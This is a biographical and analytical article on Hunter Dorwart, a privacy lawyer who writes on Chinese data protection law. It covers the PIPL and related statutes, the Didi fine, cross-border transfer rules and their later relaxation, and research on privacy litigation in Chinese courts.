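# Hunter Dorwart, privacy lawyer and analyst of Chinese technology law

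## Training, early work and the laws he came to study

Hunter Dorwart is a privacy lawyer who explains Chinese technology law in English to companies and policymakers. He did so first at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data protection policy organisation based in Washington, and then at the law firm Bird & Bird in London. He mainly studies a group of laws, most of them from 2017 to 2021, that govern how companies and public bodies in China collect, store, use and export data.

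*Navigating Stricter Data Privacy Rules for Cross-Border Data Transfers With China* (Voss and Pernot-Leplay, 2023) describes rules on data exports that mix privacy with national security and have become a hurdle for many multinational companies. Such rules can complicate American lawsuits, in which a party can usually demand relevant documents from the other side, a procedure called discovery. If the documents are on a server in China, their holder needs the Chinese government's approval before sending them to a foreign court and risks fines in the millions of dollars without it, according to Lowell, Stegmaier and colleagues in *Chinese data security laws increasingly create roadblocks for litigants seeking discovery*. A company in that position may be unable to obey both countries' laws.

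### Career before the Future of Privacy Forum

Dorwart's earliest recorded jobs were at a boutique law firm, whose name is not public, and at the International Bar Association (IBA), whose members include more than 80,000 lawyers and 190 bar associations and law societies, according to the IBA (2026). At the IBA he helped coordinate a project on the legal implications of AI and other new technologies, according to his profile at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

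He then held two jobs in telecommunications policy, one with the Telecommunications Industry Association, which sets technical standards for the industry, and one with the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator. He worked on global digital development, the term used in both his profiles. The profiles list the jobs together without dates, so it is unclear which came first.

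Dorwart joined the Global Privacy team at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) as a Policy Fellow and later became Policy Counsel. His brief was to analyse new laws and regulatory actions around the world, and his posts on FPF's *Hunter Dorwart* page include work on Indonesia's data protection bill and on open banking. Nothing in his earlier history points especially to China, and his pieces on Chinese enforcement and data transfers, from 2021 and 2022, grew out of this wider brief.

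In *Hunter Dorwart*, a profile that Bird & Bird supplied to the law firm directory The Legal 500, Dorwart writes that he has lived and worked in the United States, Europe and China. None of these profiles mentions his law school, degree, bar admissions, any study of Chinese, when he was in China or why he turned to its law.

### How China came to have three data laws

Matsumi, Hallinan and colleagues (2023) published Dorwart's paper *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* (2022) in their volume *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 15*. The paper is mainly about courts, but it opens with a long account of how the legal framework came about, beginning in the 1980s. A common Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, meant a shameful secret. As the country moved towards a market economy, people came to expect, for instance, some privacy around family and schooling and the freedom to decline a question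 on a sensitive topic.

Data protection, by contrast, developed from the late 1990s alongside the government's wider efforts to control the internet, which included monitoring network traffic, collecting reports of cyber incidents and protecting critical infrastructure. This helps explain why laws that a European reader would expect to be about individual rights contain so much language about security.

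Offices under the State Council, China's cabinet, began work on a general data protection law in 2001 and proposed a draft in 2005. The government chose instead to pass rules sector by sector, including data protection duties in a 2013 consumer law. Dorwart gives two reasons why it later moved to a general law. One was public anger over the abuse of personal data. In a notorious case, phone scammers obtained the details of a high school student in Shandong province from a badly run school database and defrauded her, and she then died of a heart attack. The other was a growing belief among Chinese leaders that dependence on foreign technology left the country exposed.

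The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 came first. Network operators must meet its security requirements, some of which cover personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure are also subject to data localization: they must store certain data inside China and pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. The law's rules on personal information relied mainly on consent.

The Data Security Law followed in the summer of 2021 and covers all data, personal or not. It provides for classifying data, including a category of "important data" that bear on national security or the public interest, and sets rules for their security and transfer. It also provides for a marketplace in data, because the government wants companies to trade and use data as well as guard them.

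The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. This was the country's first comprehensive data protection law. It governs the "handling" of personal information, from collection to publication, by companies and public bodies. It also extended the Cybersecurity Law's localization duty to state organs and to any organisation whose personal data exceed a certain volume.

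The three laws overlap, and a company can easily fall under all of them. For example, a foreign carmaker with a Chinese subsidiary has to make its computer network meet the Cybersecurity Law's requirements. Its detailed data about roads or charging stations may come under the Data Security Law even if they don't identify anyone. Its drivers' names and movements are personal information under the PIPL, which has stricter rules for sensitive data such as an individual's location.

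The fourth law is the Civil Code, which the legislature approved in May 2020 and which took effect in 2021. It distinguishes privacy from personal information. Privacy covers a person's "peace of life" and the spaces, activities and information they do not want others to know about. Entering someone's hotel room or eavesdropping can violate it, even if no database is involved. The provisions on personal information look more like modern data protection law, with duties to obtain consent and publish the rules of processing. Because the Code applies to civil matters generally, people can invoke it against almost anyone, unless a more specific law takes precedence.

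Much of the practical detail is in the ministry regulations and technical standards that supplement these statutes. The scholarly article *China's emerging data protection framework* treats the two laws of 2021 as the end of only a first phase of law-making, and further rules did follow. In September 2024 the State Council issued a regulation on network data security, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Dong and Xia, in *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime Part III*, describe it as a comprehensive framework for data exports and for the protection of data on platforms.

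### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, personal data and AI services. It was formed in a reorganisation of the central bureaucracy, and Dorwart calls it "supra-ministerial", meaning that it sits above the ordinary ministries. It leads enforcement of the PIPL, though other regulators can apply the law in their own fields. It also controls much of the flow of personal data out of China, since it organises the security assessments and drafts the standard contract that exporters can use.

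Penalties under the PIPL come in two tiers. For an ordinary violation, the regulator can issue a warning, order a correction and confiscate unlawful income, and a company that refuses to correct the violation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, about $150,000. Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s New Comprehensive Data Protection Law*, an analysis from before the law took effect, noted that the statute does not specify whether the 5% applies to revenue in China or worldwide, a difference that could be enormous for a multinational.

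In Dorwart's account, regulators use more than fines. They often formulate guidelines before a law passes or an enforcement action becomes public, and they rely on informal relationships with industry leaders. Compliance therefore depends heavily on understanding what the central authorities want. A foreign lawyer who waits for the final text of a statute, or for a court to interpret it, may be starting late.

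### How the PIPL compares with European law

The drafters of the PIPL used the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a reference, and the two laws have much in common. Both define personal information broadly, as information about an identified or identifiable person. The PIPL's "personal information handler" corresponds to the GDPR's "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data. Under both laws, individuals can ask to see, correct or delete their data, or to move them to another service. Organisations must assess the risks before certain kinds of processing, and some must appoint a data protection officer. Both laws also apply to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people within the jurisdiction or analyse their behaviour.

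The PIPL defines sensitive information more broadly than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR has a closed list of special categories, such as health and religious belief, while the PIPL covers any information whose leak or illegal use could lead to discrimination or seriously endanger a person or their property. The PIPL gives examples, including financial accounts and location tracking, but does not limit the definition to them.

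The PIPL also regulates automated decision-making, in which software uses personal data to assess people and make decisions about them. The results must be transparent and fair, and companies may not use such software to charge people unreasonably different prices. If a decision seriously affects someone's interests, that person can demand an explanation and can refuse the decision if software alone made it. The GDPR has provisions on the same subject, but Dorwart notes that there is debate about how closely the two sets of rules correspond in practice.

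A difference that companies notice quickly is in the lawful grounds for using personal data. Under the PIPL a handler needs at least one of these:

- the person's consent;
- necessity for a contract with the person, or for managing staff under labour rules or a collective contract;
- necessity for a duty under statute;
- a public health incident, or an emergency that threatens life, health or property;
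- news reporting and similar activities in the public interest, within reasonable limits;
- reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public;
- other circumstances set out in laws and regulations.

The list does not include the GDPR's ground of "legitimate interests". In Europe, this ground lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it has a good enough reason, such as preventing fraud, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh that reason. Companies in China had long asked for a similar ground.

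How much the omission matters depends on how one reads the rest of the law. Dorwart writes that the PIPL still relies heavily on consent for most processing. The Future of Privacy Forum put more weight on the change from earlier Chinese law, since the PIPL treats the grounds equally and no longer puts consent first. It also thought that later regulations might add a ground like legitimate interests, and saw the late insertion of the clause on managing staff as a sign of movement in that direction. The two readings are compatible, because consent is formally only one ground among seven, but other articles require it for disclosing data to others, handling the data of children under 14 (where a parent must give it) and sending data abroad. A company that relies on another ground at the start may therefore well have to ask for consent later.

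The two systems differ most in enforcement. EU law requires each member state to have a supervisory authority that is independent of the government. The PIPL creates no such body, and the CAC is part of the central state apparatus. Like the GDPR, the PIPL applies to public bodies, and Dorwart stresses that it does restrict what they may do, particularly at the local level. But when a state agency breaks the rules, a higher authority in the same hierarchy orders it to correct the violation, and secrecy laws can exempt an agency from notifying people. Dorwart argues that lawyers from Europe or the United States should rethink their assumptions about how courts and regulators relate to government, and approach China "on its own terms". This advice is sound and explains why similar wording can produce different results, but it leaves open how well the Chinese arrangement protects anyone from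 the state.

The PIPL also has aims that most data protection laws lack. The government can put foreign organisations on a public list, and restrict or bar transfers of personal information to them, if they infringe the rights of Chinese citizens or endanger national security or the public interest. China may retaliate against countries whose data protection measures discriminate against it, and the Data Security Law and the Export Control Law contain similar powers. The PIPL also requires official approval before data go to a foreign court or police force.

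Even the ordinary rules on exporting personal data depart from the European model. The EU can declare another country's protection "adequate" and then let data flow there without further safeguards, but the PIPL has no such mechanism. The FPF analysis traces this choice to Chinese academics who saw the European and American transfer systems as exclusive blocs. The law refers instead to mutual recognition of rules and standards with other countries. In the meantime, an exporter must show that the transfer is necessary and then pass a government security assessment, obtain a certificate from a specialist body or sign a contract with the foreign recipient, unless another rule provides a further route. The contract looked like the simplest option for many companies, but the CAC had not yet released the standard text when Dorwart drafted his paper.

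## Work at the Future of Privacy Forum on enforcement and data transfers, 2021 to 2022

Dorwart was contributing to the Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) work on China by the spring of 2021. That May, the Cyberspace Administration of China released draft rules on the data that cars collect, and Chelsey Colbert, who wrote about them for FPF, thanked him for his help. By February 2022 he was signing his work as Policy Counsel. No public source says when he joined or left, but one piece on his FPF page covers a law that Indonesia enacted in October 2022.

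Dorwart's known work on another Asia-Pacific country is the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) piece *Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Bill*. Unlike China's legislators, Indonesia's included legitimate interests among the grounds for using personal data and dropped a data localization rule from an earlier draft. Companies may send data abroad if the data stay protected to the standard of Indonesian law. In *Developments in Open Banking* (2022), Dorwart, Berrick and colleagues compared how ten jurisdictions regulate services that use customers' bank data, for example to fill in a tax return. FPF prepared that report for a conference it held with the OECD in March 2022.

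### The Didi case

Didi Chuxing, China's leading ride-hailing company, raised about $4 billion by listing its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company and barred it from signing up new users until the review was over. Regulators then told Didi to remove 25 related apps from app stores, and announced reviews of three other Chinese companies.

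A cybersecurity review is an official check for risks to national security. The procedure dated from June 2020 and had a fairly narrow purpose. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", in sectors such as energy and telecommunications, had to consider whether the network products and services they used might endanger national security and, if so, apply to the CAC for a review. The CAC had never publicly opened one before.

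The case ended on 21 July 2022 with a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. The CAC also fined Didi's chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*, translated the decision and a CAC official's answers to journalists. The official listed 16 violations, many of which involved collecting more personal data than the service needed. Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million facial recognition records, and it had stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text. The official said Didi had also endangered national security, but the details would stay secret. By then Didi had lost almost 80% of its market value and left the New York exchange, according to Zhang, in *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data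 Enforcement*.

Dorwart and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, a colleague at FPF, had written about the case in its first weeks. Their FPF essay, *Spotlight on the Emerging Chinese Data Protection Framework*, draws four conclusions from very little official information. The CAC had named the rules it was applying but had published no detailed reasons.

They concluded that the label "critical information infrastructure operator" could fit any tech company, which would extend the localization duty to far more companies. They inferred this from the CAC's use of the review procedure on Didi. The procedure was for these operators, so the CAC must regard a ride-hailing company as one of them. Later events did not settle whether Didi was such an operator. The CAC said in 2022 that Didi's conduct had put critical infrastructure at risk, which does not establish that Didi operated any. On 10 July 2021, a week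 after opening the case, the CAC had also proposed extending reviews to any company whose data handling might affect national security, which suggests that the old wording fit Didi poorly. By February 2022, Dorwart was more careful and listed ride-hailing among the businesses whose status is hard to determine.

Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna also thought that data about people's journeys were likely to count as important data. According to reports they cited, the CAC had asked Didi to change its mapping function before the listing. They added that American law did not require Didi to disclose this kind of user data, so the Chinese government may have been overcautious. China's rules for car data contain their own definition of important data, which supports the general link between mobility and security. It is less clear whether that link explains the Didi case, because the CAC treated 167 million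 precise location records as excessive collection of personal information in its published findings and has kept its findings on national security secret.

They were right about penalties. They predicted that the new framework would "likely not be a paper tiger", and Didi's fine came to more than 4% of its annual revenue, close to the PIPL's 5% ceiling, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). But the fine gives little indication of the penalty for an ordinary violation, since the CAC official called the punishment "special and different from regular administrative punishment".

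Finally, they concluded that the government was using data protection to pursue wider policy goals. The review might have been meant to get Chinese technology companies to list in Hong Kong or Shanghai instead of New York. This fits the rule changes proposed on 10 July, under which a company holding the personal information of over 1 million users would have to file for a review before listing abroad, but not before listing in Hong Kong. Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, later wrote that the investigation appeared to be retaliation for Didi ignoring the CAC's advice to complete a security check before listing in New York. The CAC has not confirmed this, and it did not mention the listing when it announced the fine. Still, the timing and the exception for Hong Kong suggest that the case was not only about privacy.

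### Critics of the fine

Several specialists objected to how the CAC had justified the penalty. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi noted that a cybersecurity case had become a privacy case without explanation. The change allowed a far larger fine, since the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law have much lower caps than the PIPL. Shi also questioned the CAC's authority to sign the decision alone. On Shi's reading, the PIPL lets the CAC coordinate privacy work but leaves enforcement to State Council departments.

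Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School pointed out that the CAC never explained how it had calculated the fine, so other companies could not tell what similar conduct would cost them. China's market regulator, by contrast, had published a detailed decision when it fined the online retailer Alibaba. A year earlier, Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna had noted that it was hard to see who had started the Didi case, because twelve ministries help coordinate cybersecurity reviews and more than six agencies were investigating the company's listing.

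The most serious objection, which both Shi and Zhang raised, is that the CAC applied the law retroactively. The PIPL took effect in November 2021, but the CAC counted conduct going back to June 2015. The CAC official said the violations had continued to the present and had therefore broken each new law as it came into force. This would justify punishing Didi for what it did after November 2021, but not for the whole seven years. The official also cited a total of 64.7 billion pieces of data without saying how many Didi had handled since the PIPL took effect. The objection seems correct unless the secret part of the file contains an answer.

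### The guide to data localization

The Future of Privacy Forum published Dorwart's 20-page guide *Demystifying Data Localization in China* on 21 February 2022. It covers which data a company may send out of China and how. He wrote that Chinese localization rules were cumbersome and hindered the free flow of data, but that they did not keep all data in the country. Whether a company must store data in China depends on the company and the kind of data it has.

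Operators of critical infrastructure and companies with large volumes of personal data must store data in China, and any company that has important data must keep that data there too. Some industries, such as carmaking and credit reporting, have their own rules, which usually also require local storage. All these companies can still send the data abroad if they have a business need and the authorities approve.

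The category of "important data" gave companies the most trouble. A draft regulation of November 2021 defined it by the harm that could follow if someone damaged, leaked or misused the data. Its examples included designs under export control, national health statistics and anything that might affect the security of the deep seas. An earlier draft standard had set out 27 categories, which critics in China found unwieldy. Statistics drawn from a very large set of personal information may be important data, although personal information in itself is not. Companies were supposed to identify the important data they held and share a list of it with the authorities. Dorwart warned that the definition was so broad it could cover all the data an operator of critical infrastructure generated in China.

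Much of the guide is based on drafts such as the *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)*, which Creemers and Dorwart (2021) had translated into English for DigiChina two months earlier.

### One company in ten steps

The guide takes companies through ten steps. Suppose that a Dutch clothing retailer has a subsidiary in Shanghai with 600,000 customers on its books. It wants analysts in Amsterdam to study what 150,000 members of its loyalty club bought during the year. In February 2022 the steps would have gone like this:

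1. *Does Chinese law apply, and is this a transfer?* The retailer handles personal information in China, so the law applies. The data could stay on a server in Shanghai and it would probably still be a transfer, because a draft guideline from 2017 included giving people abroad access to data.
2. *What kind of company is it?* A clothes shop is not critical infrastructure and has no special data rules of its own. Dorwart calls such a company a "general" controller, a term he made up for the guide.
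3. *What kind of data does it have?* Names and purchases are personal information. The retailer checks its sales statistics and finds no important data.
4. *Does it need a security assessment by the CAC?* Under the draft rules, a company needed one if it handled the personal information of 1 million people, or if it sent abroad that of more than 100,000 people or the sensitive information of more than 10,000. The retailer is under the first limit with 600,000 customers but over the second with 150,000 club members, so it must apply. The CAC would look at whether the transfer was necessary, how well the recipient protected data and how easily the Dutch police could obtain them. Approval would last two years.
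5. *Does it need a cybersecurity review as well?* No. Dorwart thought that foreign companies would rarely have to worry about the procedure used on Didi.
6. *Does an exception apply?* The draft regulation exempted transfers necessary for a contract with the customer or to protect someone's life, health or property. Studying shopping habits is neither, and the exemption would not have released a company from a compulsory assessment anyway.
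7. *Which legal route will it use?* The retailer has no choice, since it needs the assessment. It must also tell customers who will receive their data and why, and obtain their separate consent to the transfer.
8. *Is there a treaty?* China had signed none that would help.
9. *Will a contractor process the data?* If the retailer hires an Indian software firm to run the analysis, their agreement must set out the purpose, the method and the types of data. The retailer generally remains liable for the transfer.
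10. *Has a foreign court or police force demanded the data?* If a Dutch court orders the retailer to hand over records stored in Shanghai, it needs the approval of the Chinese authorities first.

With only 80,000 club members, the retailer would not have needed an assessment and could have chosen its route at step 7. But the standard contract was not yet available and there was no explanation of how certification would work, so Dorwart suggested that some companies might volunteer for an assessment.

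### How the transfer rules have changed

The first round of rule-making kept the thresholds in the guide. The Cyberspace Administration of China's final assessment measures, *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), took effect on 1 September 2022 and added a counting period that ran from 1 January of the previous year. Rules on filing the standard contract followed on 1 June 2023, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

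On 22 March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) significantly relaxed the system, with immediate effect, in its *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow*. The table shows the limits for companies that do not operate critical infrastructure.

| | Draft rules in Dorwart's guide | From September 2022 | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment because of data exported | More than 100,000 people, or 10,000 if sensitive | 100,000 people, or 10,000 if sensitive, since 1 January of the previous year | 1 million people, or 10,000 if sensitive, since 1 January of the current year |
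| Assessment because of data held | 1 million people | 1 million people | No such limit |
| Standard contract or certification | Exports below the limits | Exports below the limits | 100,000 to 1 million people, or fewer than 10,000 if sensitive |
| How long an assessment lasts | Two years | Two years | Three years |

The Dutch retailer, with its 150,000 club members, no longer needs an assessment and can instead sign the standard contract or obtain a certificate. If it sent the data of only 80,000 people and none of it was sensitive, it would need neither, though it would still have to meet the PIPL's other duties, such as informing its customers. If the data included even a few customers' bank details, the retailer would need the contract or certificate, because the exemption below 100,000 people does not cover sensitive information.

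The exemption for contracts also became much more useful. It now covers transfers necessary for purposes such as cross-border shopping, payments and hotel bookings, even when the volume would otherwise require an assessment. If a customer in Shanghai orders a coat from the Amsterdam warehouse, the retailer can send the address there without using any of the three routes.

According to China's State Council, companies do not have to submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told them or publicly announced that the data qualify. This removes much of the uncertainty that Dorwart described at step 3. Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025) reported that the CAC said in April 2025 that the export rules do not apply to all data. Dorwart had made the same point three years earlier.

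A free trade zone can also draw up a "negative list" of the data that still need an assessment, a contract or a certificate, and companies in the zone can export other data without them. Such lists covered 17 fields, including cars, medicines and retail, according to CAC answers translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. Shanghai expanded its list in May 2026, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026) cautions that the benefit depends on the industry and the data, so the retailer would have to check both before relying on a list.

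Certification was the last of the three transfer routes to get detailed rules, almost four years after Dorwart's guide came out. The CAC and the market regulator issued the measures in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026). Zhou, in *China Releases Certification Measures for Cross-Border Data Transfers*, calls them the final piece of the framework. Dorwart had expected the standard contract "in the near term" and gave no date for certification.

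Enforcement has continued under the looser rules. In July 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced a 10 million yuan fine for the local arm of Ctrip, a travel company, for exporting personal information without meeting the assessment requirements. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) describes it as the highest fine so far for breaking the transfer rules, though it is about one eight-hundredth of Didi's. Because exports needed for flight and hotel bookings are exempt, China Briefing infers that Ctrip was also exporting data that its bookings did not require. The regulator did not say which data Ctrip had sent abroad or what it had done wrong, so lawyers again had to work out the reasons for the fine.

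## Research on whether Chinese courts enforce privacy rights, 2021 to 2022

China's top authorities imposed the Didi fine and issued the export rules. In two papers from the same period, Dorwart asked what ordinary people could achieve by going to court.

His journal article *Platform regulation from the bottom up* compares data protection litigation in the United States and China. Plaintiffs face barriers in both countries, but for different reasons. In the United States, much depends on whether a plaintiff can show concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), for example, a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the flags in federal court if the agency had never sent their files to anyone.

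In China, the difficulty of enforcing privacy rights has more to do with the courts' place in the state. Dorwart argues in *Chinese Data Protection in Transition* that the government has historically used law to pursue its social goals, and that courts rank below other institutions and struggle to enforce their own orders.

He wrote that second paper for the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, held in Brussels in May 2022, which led to the volume by Matsumi and colleagues. An earlier draft on FPF's website carries a request not to cite it and may differ from the published chapter. The draft dates from the second half of 2021, when the PIPL was just coming into force, and none of the judgments it discusses applies that law.

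### Three ways to court

The Civil Code lets people sue over an intrusion into their privacy or the misuse of their personal information. Many plaintiffs in the cases Dorwart studied relied mainly on other grounds, such as breach of contract or consumer law, and cited the Code in support.

The PIPL added a right to sue a handler that refuses a request, such as a request to delete data. Normally the victim must prove that the defendant was at fault, but under Article 69 of the PIPL, a handler whose use of personal information has harmed someone must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. If a shop leaks a customer's phone number and scammers use it, the customer does not have to find out what was wrong with the shop's security, but still has to show that the leak came from this shop and caused a loss. That is hard if dozens of companies hold the same number. The draft does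 not discuss this reversed burden of proof, although it is one of the PIPL's main incentives to sue.

The third way is public interest litigation. If a violation affects many people, Article 70 of the PIPL allows prosecutors and some other organisations to sue on the public's behalf. Most Chinese litigation over personal information is of this kind, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers. If a government body neglects its duties, prosecutors can also send it a recommendation, then sue if it does not comply.

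### The cases in the draft

Dorwart searched China Judgments Online, an official database, and listed 16 cases from 2014 to 2021. Eight relied on the Civil Code and one on consumer law. Five were criminal prosecutions, mostly for trading in personal data, and two were public interest cases. He writes that privacy litigation is growing in scale and frequency but gives no totals. Sixteen cases are too few to show a trend. He also warns that most disputes in China end in mediation or a settlement, so judgments give an incomplete picture.

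Most of the civil disputes were small. A court in Guangdong ruled against a man who had pointed a surveillance camera at his neighbour's door. Another in Sichuan ruled against a dry cleaner that had posted a customer's address and phone number on social media. Dorwart found no case in which a private individual unconnected to a business won as the defendant.

Companies did better. The operator of an app that disclosed used cars' maintenance records won because it had collected the records lawfully and removed identifying details first. In Chongqing, a borrower sued a lending platform for reporting his default to a government credit database, which made it harder for him to get a mortgage. He lost because the platform had taken reasonable steps to check the information and had shown it to nobody else. But an employee in Beijing won against a company that had dismissed him for missing work.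 The court held that the company could ask for proof of a medical condition but not for the details.

Dorwart writes that courts were even more reluctant to side with plaintiffs against public bodies, but his evidence is thin. In one of his two examples, a man sued a town government for naming him as the person who had requested information from it. The court accepted that naming him served the public interest in open government. In the other, someone sued a civil affairs bureau for refusing to release information about a recently divorced person. That plaintiff also lost, but only because the court was protecting the divorced person's privacy.

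### The Hangzhou zoo case

The best-known case on the list began in 2019, when Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a safari park in Hangzhou. His annual pass had originally used fingerprints, but the park had then told him to register his face. The court rejected his consumer law claim because the park had been open about its conditions when it sold the pass, but found that the park had breached the contract by adding the face scan without his agreement. Guo got his money back, and the court ordered the park to delete his biometric data.

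In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Mark Jia calls this a "modest victory". The park and others like it could go on scanning faces. The reasoning was also narrow, because a visitor who had agreed to face scans when buying the pass could not have made the same argument. The case became a symbol of resistance to facial recognition, but it provides little evidence of whether the new privacy rights work. Dorwart describes Guo as still appealing when the Supreme People's Court issued rules on facial recognition in summer 2021, but the appeal court had already given its final judgment that April.

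Some people got a similar result without suing. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote a letter objecting to her neighbourhood committee's plan to make residents scan their faces to enter the compound. The committee made the scans optional, according to Jia.

### Courts in second place

Dorwart concluded that litigation would keep growing but remain secondary to the central regulators' work. Several agencies can often oversee the same company under the same law, so companies pay close attention to all of them. The regulators can also punish one large company to warn the rest, as the CAC did with Didi. He expected courts to matter most in smaller disputes and in places that regulators in Beijing find hard to reach.

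Courts could help where local officials apply national laws selectively, but local governments can be more powerful than the courts, so a judgment against a well-connected defendant may achieve nothing. Dorwart partly acknowledges this difficulty.

He also expected courts to clarify vague terms in the law, and they have. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court released its first guiding cases on data rights, which are meant to help judges decide similar cases consistently. One concerned an English-learning app that required users to enter their occupation and learning goals before they could log in. The company could not claim that it needed this information for its contract with users, because the app's core functions would have worked without it, according to China Justice Observer's *China’s Top Court Defines Legal Boundaries for Data Rights* (2026).

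The Guangzhou Internet Court had applied similar reasoning in September 2023 to a French hotel group that shared a Chinese customer's details with affiliates abroad for marketing. The customer won about €2,600, according to the case note *China* (2025). That is a small sum for a lawsuit, but the court's ruling that marketing is not part of a hotel booking matters to any international chain.

Courts can also refer problems to regulators. A court in Zhejiang found that an estate agency had broken the PIPL by collecting images of people's faces without consent, and suggested that the local market regulator investigate. According to Jia, the regulator fined the agency and made surprise inspections of similar businesses. This is close to the supporting role that Dorwart had in mind.

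### What the numbers show

Chinese courts concluded twice as many data-related cases in 2024 as in 2021, according to Cao's *Top court releases landmark data-related cases to guide adjudication* (2025). But the category seems broad, since the guiding cases also cover data ownership and unfair competition between companies. Suits about personal information alone may be much rarer. The Beijing court that hears appeals from the city's internet court handled only 66 civil cases on personal information rights in three years, although the number rose each year, according to MLex's *Local Beijing court outlines legal standards for data-privacy cases* (2025). Both figures fit Dorwart's view that litigation would grow from a low base without becoming the main form of enforcement.

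Public interest cases grew much faster and then declined. The table combines figures from Jia, Chambers and China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026), which may count cases slightly differently.

| Period | Prosecutors' public interest cases on personal information |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 147 |
| 2020 | 750 |
| 2021 | 2,276 |
| January to September 2022 | 5,188 |
| 2023 | More than 6,300 |
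| January to November 2025 | 4,086 |

Many of these cases never reach a judge. In 2021 China's top prosecution office published 11 model cases on personal information, and in more than half of them prosecutors only urged a government body to follow the law. The bodies always complied, according to Jia.

A recent case in Shanghai followed the same pattern. Doctors and ambulance workers had sold funeral businesses more than 800 sets of information about people who had died, including their relatives' phone numbers. Prosecutors opened a case on 11 July 2025 and sent the district health commission a recommendation on 31 July. The commission penalised the hospital, suspended doctors and had the relatives' details taken off ambulance screens, China Daily reported. This was probably quicker for the families than a lawsuit, but one part of the state was correcting another, and the families had no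 control over the process.

Dorwart thought that prosecutors might soon turn to the big platforms, and he pointed to two recent cases. Prosecutors in Beijing had sued over WeChat's compliance with child protection law in August 2021, and the video app Kuaishou had settled a suit in Hangzhou about collecting children's data without telling their parents. The cases that prosecutors publicised in January 2026 were mostly smaller, involving matters such as car parks, face scans in housing compounds and ticket touts. An official called them "small yet pivotal". If those cases are typical, public interest suits have ended up closer to the small disputes that Dorwart expected the courts to handle anyway.

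Criminal law plays a larger part in enforcing privacy rights than Dorwart's thesis suggests. China Daily reported that prosecutors charged more than 5,400 people over personal information in the first 11 months of 2025. *Chinese courts intensify crackdown on cyber crimes* (Cao, 2026) suggests that the Supreme People's Court's annual report of March 2026 also presented its progress on personal information as part of a fight against crime. The example was two young people imprisoned for finding and spreading others' private details online.

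### Can the law restrain the state?

Rogier Creemers, who translated the 2021 draft data regulations with Dorwart, finds no meaningful constraint on the state in China's data laws. EU Cyber Direct's *data protection in china* gives reasons for a similar view. The PIPL mostly targets private industry, and its short section on state bodies leaves them wide discretion. The GDPR exists to protect fundamental rights from infringement by anyone, and the Chinese legal order has no meaningful equivalent of those rights.

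Dorwart disagrees, at least in part. He writes that his paper is partly meant to show that Chinese data protection law does let people enforce their rights against public bodies, but he cites no case in which someone won against a government office. Later evidence also supports Creemers's view. In published civil judgments, plaintiffs are significantly more likely to win against private defendants than against public organisations. The PIPL has improved their chances against private defendants but has had no significant effect on their chances against public-sector ones.

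Still, "no meaningful constraint" is too strong for the lowest levels of government. In Jiangxi province, a county agricultural bureau posted the identity numbers, addresses and bank accounts of more than 1,000 farmers online and took them down after prosecutors intervened. Officials at that level have to follow the rules when a higher authority wants them to, but citizens have no dependable way to make them comply. None of these cases involves the central government or the security services.

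Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, explains why an autocracy would want such a system. Three common explanations are that privacy law builds trust in the digital economy, extends China's influence abroad and protects national security. He accepts that each played a part but thinks the main reason was legitimacy. Life in China moved online quickly, and leaks, fraud and intrusive apps made people angry. Passing and enforcing privacy laws let the leadership present itself as the people's protector against criminals, greedy companies and careless local officials. Jia argues that this also made people less likely to criticise the state's own surveillance, and that China's leaders adopted privacy law to maintain that surveillance.

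This would account for much of what Dorwart found. Suits against neighbours, shops and apps do the leadership no harm and make it look responsive. After the zoo judgment, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, told readers in a commentary that they could "bravely say 'no' to facial recognition". The commentary criticised companies and state organs that misuse personal information but did not mention surveillance by the central government. Courts also choose which judgments to publicise, so collections of model cases are a poor guide to an ordinary plaintiff's chances. Plaintiffs won all ten of the model privacy cases that the high courts of Guangdong and Zhejiang released in 2022.

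Jia's evidence has its own weakness, because he relies heavily on speeches, state media and model cases, where a government would probably talk about protecting the public whatever its real motives were. Xi Jinping, for instance, mentioned personal information alongside food and drug safety in his 2022 report to the Communist Party's congress, rather than in the passages on digital trade. That is good evidence of how the leadership wants people to see privacy law, but weaker evidence that legitimacy mattered more than security, especially as the CAC kept its national security findings against Didi secret.

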